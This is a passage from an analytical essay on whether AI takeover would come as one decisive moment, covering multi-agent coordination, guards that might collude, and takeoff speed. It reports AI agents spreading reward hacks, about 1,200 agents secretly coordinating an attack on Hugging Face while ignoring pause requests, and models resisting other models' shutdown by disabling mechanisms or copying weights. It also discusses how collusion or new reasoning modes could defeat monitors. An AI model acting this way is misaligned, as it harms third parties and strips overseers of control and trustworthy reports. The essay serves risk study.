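OpenAI went further still on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

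The proposal's logic differs from that of the 2025 statement. A company that learns by releasing its models finds some problems after release. Requiring safeguards first makes most sense if some mistakes might be impossible to fix later. A series of thresholds like this is closer to Marks's "critical tries" than to a single moment or a steady process of learning.

### Harms's reply to Collier

Harms, who works at MIRI, wrote that he was confused by Collier's inference that continuous progress gives more than one shot. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he agrees that going slowly helps and would like laws that slow AI down. But he argues that for gradual progress to offer hope, the work people do to align AIs on Monday must also remain relevant on Tuesday.

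Harms doesn't think continuous progress has to be slow, either. His example is *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that extends existing trends and ends in an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. Collier had used the same scenario for the opposite purpose, because its AIs compete and grow more power-hungry over years, giving people plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replies that people in the scenario do get warnings and fail to stop in time. He thinks developers are already in this position, with a steady trickle of warning signs that are never blatant enough to make most of them change course.

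He also rejects Collier's account of Yudkowsky's view. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks current work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. If a problem is hard enough, people can make smooth progress on it for a decade and still be nowhere near a solution when they need one.

Harms illustrates what he means by one shot with a killer asteroid that astronomers notice so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. We already have spacecraft, and flying them has taught us a lot that would be useful. But we would still get only one shot, however closely the mission resembled earlier ones, because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

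Dangerous AI might also be unlike anything before it. An AI that can't take over has little reason to plan a takeover, so the first one that can might be the first to put serious effort into scheming. Harms says this is hard to judge. The uncertainty worries him, but he says neither the danger nor the claim about one shot depends on it.

Harms then tries to give the best version of Collier's argument. In a role-playing game, players fight weak enemies until they are strong enough for the final boss. People could likewise fail with weaker AIs, improve, and be ready for the ones where failure would be catastrophic. Harms sees some truth in this, so long as it doesn't make people overconfident. But he says they would only be learning from failures at related goals, which are probably easier. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, people might learn something useful, but they would still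 have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

Harms is right that a safe test doesn't count as the first critical try. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. Nobody would call that a first attempt to stop a killer asteroid, though it would improve the odds that a real attempt succeeds. But his comparison, like Yudkowsky's to space probes, can't show that we are likely to fail on the first critical try.

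### Collier's answer

Clara Collier admitted in the comments under his post that her wording about an intelligence explosion was too strong, but she still thinks the book's story needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In that story, an AI called Sable starts work one evening and has a workable escape plan by morning.

One commenter objected that Sable just has more of the same general abilities as earlier models, and that the engineering advances behind it are no bigger than those between real generations of models. Collier answered that the authors can't treat Sable as just a more intense version of earlier AIs and also assume that the lessons from those AIs' failures wouldn't help to contain it.

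The commenter answered that safeguards have often failed in ways that surprised their makers. In late 2022, for example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier finds this more persuasive than the book's own argument, but she points out that supervision has also worked many times. To her, the failures show that we should be very careful as the margin for error shrinks. She also objects to the book's repeated description of an AI's capabilities as "deep" and the methods of control as "shallow". She says the AI's victory sounds inevitable only because of these adjectives.

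Her main objection is that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims too much. She would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She says only that gradual progress might save us. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over, since that depends partly on how people and other AIs respond. The book sets out to show that nothing anyone now plans to do can work, and she can't see how anyone could be certain of that without a radical break in AI progress.

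She is right that certainty needs another premise, but the one Harms attributes to Yudkowsky would work as well as a break. If alignment is so hard that people won't solve it in the time they have, they will fail however smoothly AI improves. But Yudkowsky would then have to show that the problem is that hard even for researchers with years more experience and much better AI to help them, and the claim that there is only one shot doesn't show this.

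Suppose both sides use "try" to mean running an AI that could, if misaligned, cause a disaster from which humanity can't recover. Failures with weaker AIs are then practice, as Harms says. Collier can accept that without giving up her main point, and Harms agrees that practice helps. The two sides still disagree about how likely the first real try is to fail, given what people will have learned and built by then. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain, while Collier and Shlegeris think the preparation might be enough, though neither would want to risk everyone's life on it.

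## Would the dangerous system be a single agent?

The single-moment reading assumes that one AI becomes able to defeat humanity. In practice, a company trains a model once and then runs thousands or millions of copies of it, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done. A million copies might be able to defeat humanity together even if no single copy could, so it matters whether we count them as one agent.

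As a rough criterion, Carlsmith's 2024 essay treats a set of running AIs as one agent if they are working towards the same impartially specified consequences in the world and belong to the same lineage, meaning that they share a causal history. "Impartially" excludes goals that refer to whoever holds them. For example, two AIs that want the world to have more forests share a goal, but two that each want to stay switched on don't, because each is concerned with itself.

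Copies of one model that share such a goal are therefore one agent. A retrained successor is the same agent if the retraining preserves the goal, and so is a new AI that an old one has trained to have the same goal. Two companies' models with similar goals are separate agents because they have separate histories, just as you and your friend Bob, in Carlsmith's example, are different people even if you have the same altruistic values. Copies that each have only selfish goals are also separate agents, however alike they are. Carlsmith compares this to cloning, where an altruist's clones would count as the same person but a selfish person's wouldn't.

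He doesn't insist on this way of counting, and says that most of his argument would work with others. The criterion is also hard to apply. Developers know which copies share weights (the numbers set during training), but this shows only that the copies have a common origin, not that they share goals. And the criterion leaves out communication, so a thousand copies with the same goal would count as one agent even if they had no way to act together.

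### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith suspects that much of the talk about a first critical try is really about one agent that could win alone. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and each could have its own first critical try.

| Kind of DSA | Who could defeat humanity | What disaster requires | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent, without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
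| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to act together | All of them choose takeover and coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a fairly short period, without coordinating | All of them do so in that period | Harder still, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
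| Long-term correlation | The same, over a fairly long period | All of them do so at some point in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

The two correlation cases stretch the word "strategic", as Carlsmith admits, because the AIs have no common strategy. In his example, one AI escapes from its developer and starts copying itself onto servers in one country. Later another AI, which may not know about the first, does the same somewhere else. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans end up without power.

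The threat from AIs that can't coordinate depends heavily on how close together their escapes would have to be to cause a disaster. If humanity would lose only when every AI turned on it in the same second, such AIs would be little threat. If escapes six months apart could add up to a disaster, the world would be much more fragile, but people would also have six months to deal with the first one.

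Many AIs could also act within a few days of each other without any plan. A war or a natural disaster might improve all their chances at once, as might an open attempt by one AI. Others might join in because they expected to be worse off if people caught and corrected it, because they wanted a share of the winnings if it succeeded, or simply because they expected it to win. Carlsmith says this last case starts to look like coordination, although the AIs need not have communicated beforehand.

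### Guards that might change sides

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. How feasible that is depends partly on the balance of power between developers, and probably also on using AIs against other AIs. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and people may need one AI to supervise another whose behaviour they can't understand.

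Carlsmith argues that this could replace one kind of DSA with another. People may eventually build an agent so powerful that only other powerful agents can prevent it from having a unilateral DSA. The agent and its guards might then have a coordination DSA, meaning that they could defeat humanity if they all worked together. He thinks some set of AIs will probably have a coordination DSA if AI development continues unabated.

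But people might not need agents as guards. AI tools with no goals of their own could do some of the work, and so could ordinary technology whose properties people can verify. Humans could help too, including, in his more exotic scenarios, computer emulations of human brains. All of these would work better where defence is easier than attack.

Even if people need agents as guards, the guards might not be able to coordinate with the agent they are guarding. They might have no private way to communicate, for example because people monitor every channel between them. Carlsmith says the study of how AIs coordinate is neglected. He thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would work on superintelligences interacting in ways humans can't follow.

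The guards would also have to choose to join the plot, and they are more likely to all join if they are alike. Suppose four AIs watch a fifth, and a plot fails if any of the four reports it. If each has a 20% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all four join is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 20%, so the three extra copies add almost no protection.

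People already live with a similar risk from armies. An army could often overthrow its government if all its soldiers agreed to, although no soldier could do it alone. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort about such groups comes from their members' good motives and how much from other factors, which might not apply to AIs. One such factor is surely that soldiers differ in their loyalties and in what they have to lose.

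### Ten minds or millions?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027* with colleagues at his AI Futures Project, expects very little of that variety. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI favours scale because huge training runs and data centres bring huge returns. By default, he expects one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counts these as roughly "10 minds" that would decide almost everything if they were superintelligent.

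The alternative would be a distributed takeoff, in which progress came gradually from millions or billions of small clusters of chips with different owners. Kokotajlo thinks that early regulation and international coordination might make this possible, but that it won't happen by default.

He made the point mainly because he was worried about who would choose the values of those ten minds. At present nobody can, because alignment is unsolved. If it were solved, a few chief executives might choose them, which he also finds terrifying. He would accept a small number of AIs if everyone had a vote on their values.

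Kokotajlo's count depends on treating all copies of a model as one mind. The copies share a history, but Carlsmith's criterion also requires them to share a goal about the world, and a million copies working for a million different customers might not. Even if Kokotajlo is right, there are still ten minds rather than one, though ten would presumably reach an agreement much more easily than a million.

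In the comments under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak says he isn't sure it makes sense to think of the many models that will be built into the economy as "a singular entity". He expects several companies to release models at a fast pace, with only modest differences between successive versions.

He also thinks a secret is harder to keep when there are many AIs. If there are many copies of an AI, and several companies have similar AIs, some of those that try to escape may get caught, even if every copy correctly calculates whether it should try. For example, if each attempt had a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of 500 independent attempts would be over 99%.

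This works only if copies make separate attempts. If they are one agent in Carlsmith's sense, each copy gains as much from another's success as from its own, so they all have a reason to wait for the best opportunity. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to identify with later models and wait several generations for one of them to act.

A commenter asked Barak to suppose that scheming AIs were perfectly allied, so that none cared whether it took over itself or a successor did. The commenter thought that researchers might then catch only the schemers too weak to hide, which could be quite unlike the others. Researchers could try to get around this by deliberately creating schemers with conflicting goals, since those would be more likely to take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that collusion is one of the harder things to study, but thought that experiments on current models could still teach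 people something about it.

### Do copies go wrong in the same way?

One thing researchers can already measure is whether copies of a model make the same mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model's errors are perfectly consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

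The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI risk. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty can't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

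The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure for moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

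Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a takeover by a million copies of an AI is less likely, because copies that each go wrong in their own way would cause many unrelated accidents, and only errors they share could add up to a takeover. Similarly, on a small scale, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance (error that differs between answers) in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias (error they share) unchanged.

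However, these tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe training had given the models roughly the right objective for them. They warn that where the training objective itself is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve, for example in an AI that had learned to seek power. Error-incoherence is also only a share of the total error, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails or how bad the failures are.

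### How one error spreads

The copies in those experiments also worked alone. If copies can see each other's work, one copy's error may spread to all of them.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code that merely fitted the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

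Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

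Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of earlier cheats as permission to copy them, and often gave it as their reason. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Cheats spread even when they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

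Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

These agents had no common plan. In another experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when they saw a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat, and 54 of 84 cheated when they didn't, so they seem to have followed the cheater's example without needing to be persuaded. Vaid's study is a small, harmless version of what Carlsmith means by correlation, in which many AIs do the same forbidden thing in the same period without coordinating.

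But cheating on a coding test isn't an attempt to gain power, and the habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% against 32%). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were the same kind.

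Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A population of several models might therefore be much less correlated than one containing only luna. But it would be risky to rely on any particular brand for this. Vaid notes that another team, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

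### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did much more than copy each other. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company reconstructing what had happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

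The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had created the board passed its accumulated work to this better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran down. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for what they called the "collective". Others acted as recruiters, pressing agents whose budgets were running low to volunteer for such experiments.

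This was probably not one agent by Carlsmith's criterion. About 95% of the participants were copies of one internal model, but each had started out trying to pass its own test, which is a goal about itself. They cooperated because many of them had impossible tests, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Some later seem to have worked on things that helped the group but not their own task.

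The agents also disagreed with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they thought the hacking was wrong, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others gave in to pressure. One agent held back because it recognised it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

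This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent a coordination DSA by keeping AIs apart. OpenAI tried to do that and failed, with models well short of superintelligence. It thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. But during this test, OpenAI didn't use the system it had for monitoring models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

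As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents shared a narrow aim, which was to fool an automated scorer. When the agents discussed altering their records, they seemed to want to deceive the scorer rather than people. They were also wrong about the scorer, which didn't make the check they were trying to get round. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and they warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

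### Do AIs protect each other?

A coalition would be easier to form if AIs already favoured one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI from shutdown without being asked to.

The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the scenarios. A model works for a fictional company and has to grade another AI, whose true score is so low that company policy requires shutting it down. In other versions, the model has to clear a server that holds the other AI's weights. The model's memory contains a summary of past games between the two, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

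All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected another AI at least some of the time. They raised its marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. They did this more often when the other AI had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but they sometimes did it even when the other AI had not been cooperative.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports a replication with five of these models that confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so the behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among AIs. The behaviour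 also became less common, though unevenly, as models in the Qwen3.5 family got larger.

Giving a colleague a generous mark is very different from joining a plot, and each model in these scenarios acted alone. But the finding matters for Carlsmith's argument about guards, because an AI that won't report another AI is a poor guard, even if it would have been just as lenient toward a human.

### If "one agent" becomes "one correlated population"

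The first thing able to defeat humanity could be a large population of AIs, mostly copies of a few models, that tend to fail in similar ways. In that case, how well the idea of a single decisive moment still applies would depend on how similar their failures are.

If the copies share a goal about the world, and any copy's success would serve that goal equally well, the population is one agent by Carlsmith's criterion. That satisfies the single-agent assumption, but the reading still needs its other two assumptions. If the copies go wrong independently, people face a series of separate accidents, most of which they can survive and learn from.

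Evidence from 2026 suggests that current models are somewhere between a single agent and many independent ones. Copies of a model share weaknesses, such as a readiness to cheat when a task looks impossible, and they can pick up goals from each other. But what each copy pursues seems to depend heavily on its task and the messages it sees, and some copies refuse to go along with the others.

A population like that could still face a decisive moment, but it needn't be the launch of any system. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about "some Tuesday", the AIs could become able to win on an ordinary day. The danger would come from a later trigger, such as a war, an open attempt by one AI, or a bad example in a memory that millions of copies use. People would be at risk for as long as the AIs could win, which fits Marks's "critical tries" better than a single try.

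The number of AIs needed for a takeover would also matter. If it needed nearly all of them, one family of models could prevent it by refusing to take part. If it needed only a third, the copies of one popular model might be enough, and if those copies shared a goal, they would in effect act as a single agent.

Correlation between copies also helps developers. A developer who catches one copy misbehaving learns something about all the others and can withdraw them together. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model responsible for most of it. But the company had been slow to realise what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the alert that led to the investigation came only on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had rebuilt the board.

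## Does the ability to win arrive suddenly?

How much an eleven-day delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 6% in eleven days, while one that doubles every two weeks grows by about 70%. In the second case, the developer may have a much stronger model running before anyone has dealt with the old one.

The single-moment reading needs more than fast growth, however. It assumes a jump, so that one AI has almost no chance of defeating humanity and the next can hardly fail. People call at least three different things sudden:

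- A jump in ability. One new AI is far above the trend that earlier ones followed, as if several years of progress had arrived in a single model.
- Fast but smooth growth. Every AI is on the trend, but the trend is so steep that people have little time at each level.
- A smooth rise past a threshold. Ability climbs at an ordinary pace, but at some point the consequences change abruptly. A river can rise two centimetres an hour behind a levee all day, and the town stays dry until the water reaches the top.

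If AI capability jumped past the level needed to win, people would have no experience with AIs just below that level. If it rose gradually, they would have plenty of experience, but the crossing could still surprise them if nobody had measured how much capability winning takes. Yudkowsky and Soares's "some Tuesday" describes this second case.

### The argument since 2008

Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. He thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to far more capable than humanity in weeks or even hours, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. People came to call this "foom". Hanson replied that ability comes from many small innovations, which developers copy and buy from each other, so he didn't expect one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

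But Hanson also thought change could be fast. Farming and then industry had each sped up economic growth enormously. He calculated that if a third such change followed the same pattern, the world economy would double every week to a month, instead of about every fifteen years. The two men disagreed less about speed than about whether everyone would speed up together.

Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because many developers are trying to make AI useful, so before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy.

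The usual counterexample is our own species, which took over the planet with a brain built much like a chimpanzee's. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas developers work to make their AIs useful at every step.

His "slow" is still very fast, since world output now takes around twenty years to double. Output may also be the wrong measure, because an AI that a company uses only inside its own data centres adds little to world output, however capable it is.

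### Does Sable jump?

The dispute came up again in 2025 over Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which changes a lot during one night's run. Clara Collier, commenting on Harms's reply to her review, listed what she saw as new that night. Sable realises that it wants new skills and can get them by changing its own weights. It also works out how to get around its training against escaping and develops a way of thinking that its makers can't read.

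One commenter thought nearly every item on this list was wrong. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and the company's engineers built Sable to reason in numbers. The commenter accepted that the story is stranger than current trends suggest, and put it at around the 80th percentile of strangeness.

They ended up somewhat closer to agreement. Collier said that no current AI can deliberately edit itself during training to become a better reasoner, and the commenter agreed that this ability is new in the story and in some sense discontinuous. Another reader pointed out that Sable develops a new mode of thinking overnight, whoever designed the numbers, and that this makes it more capable and defeats the tools for monitoring it.

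That reader added that the monitoring could have failed without any gain in ability. An overseer with no sense of humour could control an earnest model, but if the model learned sarcasm, the overseer might not notice that its words now meant something else. People could therefore suddenly lose their understanding of an AI even if its power grew smoothly, and for those in charge that might be just as bad as a jump in power.

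Another commenter denied that there would be any special "it" to build. The commenter imagined genetic engineering that makes each generation of children a little healthier and smarter. Engineered people would gradually take over more of the important jobs and wealth, and no generation would be "the superhuman". The commenter conceded that engineered people could at some point seize power by force, but expected them to acquire it through ordinary economic and political processes. This is a good argument against a sudden jump in ability, but the concession means there is still a threshold at which seizing power by force becomes possible.

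One reader described a way that AI could make a real jump in ability. In this scenario, companies build a data centre with a million chips for language models, and then progress stalls. A few years later, somebody works out the human cortex's algorithm and runs it on the idle chips, and the AI's abilities rise sharply within a day. The weak point is the assumption that a new method works at full scale straight away. Another reader replied that new algorithms take time to scale up, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning models was taking about two years to catch up with the scale of earlier kinds of training.

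### How far apart two models can be

Even without any jump, people may meet AI in large steps, because they test particular models rather than a curve. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the step between successive models is:

step = 2^(months between models ÷ doubling time in months)

If models come out three months apart and the doubling time is four months, the step from one model to the next is a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If the doubling time is two weeks, three months contain about six and a half doublings, and the step is a factor of about 90.

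| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.07 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 1.13 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 2.8 times |

So growth can be smooth while the newest model is 90 times ahead of any tested model. Developers could narrow this gap by testing more often, including on unfinished versions of a model, but testing takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one round of its main test typically takes at least one to two weeks. If ability doubled every two weeks, the tested model could be half as capable as the newest one by the time the results arrived.

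The formula doesn't define the quantity that doubles, and an AI that scores twice as high on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as powerful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure people quote most often, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to how long people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than people do.

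Multiplying an AI's time horizon by ten is harder from some starting points than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. An apparent leap in time horizon could come from crossing a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

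Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same improvement. Temperature does have such a scale, since one degree Celsius is the same change anywhere on the thermometer. Scores can show that one AI is better than another, but not that it is three times better. If Lewis is right, whether progress looks like a jump or a smooth rise depends partly on the scale chosen.

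A large gain in ability doesn't necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. Collier doubts that intelligence is the main obstacle to a takeover. The biologists she asked were very sceptical that an AI could engineer a plague without many slow experiments, and a 90-fold gain on software tasks wouldn't make cells grow 90 times faster. But a small gain could matter enormously if it gave an AI the one ability it still needed to take over.

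### When winning is a matter of odds

Carlsmith's 2024 essay mostly treats an AI as either able or unable to take over, but he notes that any real attempt would succeed with some probability. There may then be no exact moment when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), just a series of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

What people experience would depend on when the AIs choose to act. Suppose five successive generations of AI would have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% chance of succeeding if they tried. Each generation has a 20% chance of trying, whatever its odds, and the scenario ends with the first attempt. The chance that the first two generations hold back and the third tries is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. If the AIs were more patient and had a 20% chance of trying only when their chance of success was at least 50%, none would try before the fourth generation.

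| Outcome | Any generation may try | Only those with at least even odds may try |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 32.8% | 64.0% |
| First attempt fails | 51.2% | 11.6% |
| First attempt succeeds | 16.1% | 24.4% |

When any generation of AIs may attempt a takeover, about 76% of first attempts fail, so people would probably get a frightening but survivable warning, as Barak expects. When the AIs wait for better odds, only about 32% of first attempts fail. Attempts become rarer, but takeover becomes more likely because the AIs no longer try while they are weak. If they waited for the last generation's 90% odds, people would face something close to a single decisive moment, even though the odds had risen gradually.

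So the timing could depend on the AIs' patience rather than on a jump in their abilities. But real AIs might not be patient. A model that expects to be replaced soon by one with different goals might prefer a 5% chance of success now to none later. Like us, it would have little practice with takeover attempts, so it might also misjudge its odds.

The example also assumes that the generations decide independently. If they all inherited a rash temperament, the first would try with a 1% chance of success and almost certainly fail, which would be good for everyone else. If they all inherited a patient one, people would learn very little from the early generations.

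### The pace of progress in 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was using estimated doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, at which time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 every three months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is therefore a better guide to the size of the next step than to how close AI is to a threshold.

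Nobody knows where the thresholds on this scale are. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would let an AI company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The horizon needed for a takeover must be even harder to guess.

The clearest sign of a jump dates from 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

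There was a jump as well as faster growth, though several smoother curves fitted individual measures almost as well. The three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models on such problems. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

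METR's tests have a similar bias. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues broadened them to include much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of those tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

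These results suggest that different abilities will reach human level at different times, as Barak argued. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that is poor at judging philosophy might still be extremely good at breaking into computers.

### Jumps at particular releases

Two models released in early 2026 looked like possible jumps. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve hours. If horizons doubled every four months, the increase over that period would have been about 1.5-fold, but the measured increase was 2.4-fold.

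In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, and that by March she thought this was much too low. But she didn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The true increase could have been close to zero or more than tenfold.

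The second candidate for a sudden jump is Mythos, Anthropic's model with the hacking ability of a nation state. METR added an early version to its chart in May, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. So METR's best-known test reached the limit of what it could measure just as a jump might have happened.

Anthropic's own index of ability covers the company's unreleased models as well as its public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the full index shows more than a single step up at Mythos, because the later points keep climbing faster than the old trend. He says the public models alone could fit a single step, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged.

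But they don't rule out a jump followed by faster growth. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also about 1.6 times steeper. dprkay found it hard to believe there was no jump, because Mythos Preview is so much better than Opus 4.7, but warned that the error bars are very large and the whole pattern could be noise. With so few points, a jump is hard to distinguish from a bend in the trend. People living through the change would have the same difficulty if they saw only one startling new model.

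The same chart roughly shows how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of the public ones. Two unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

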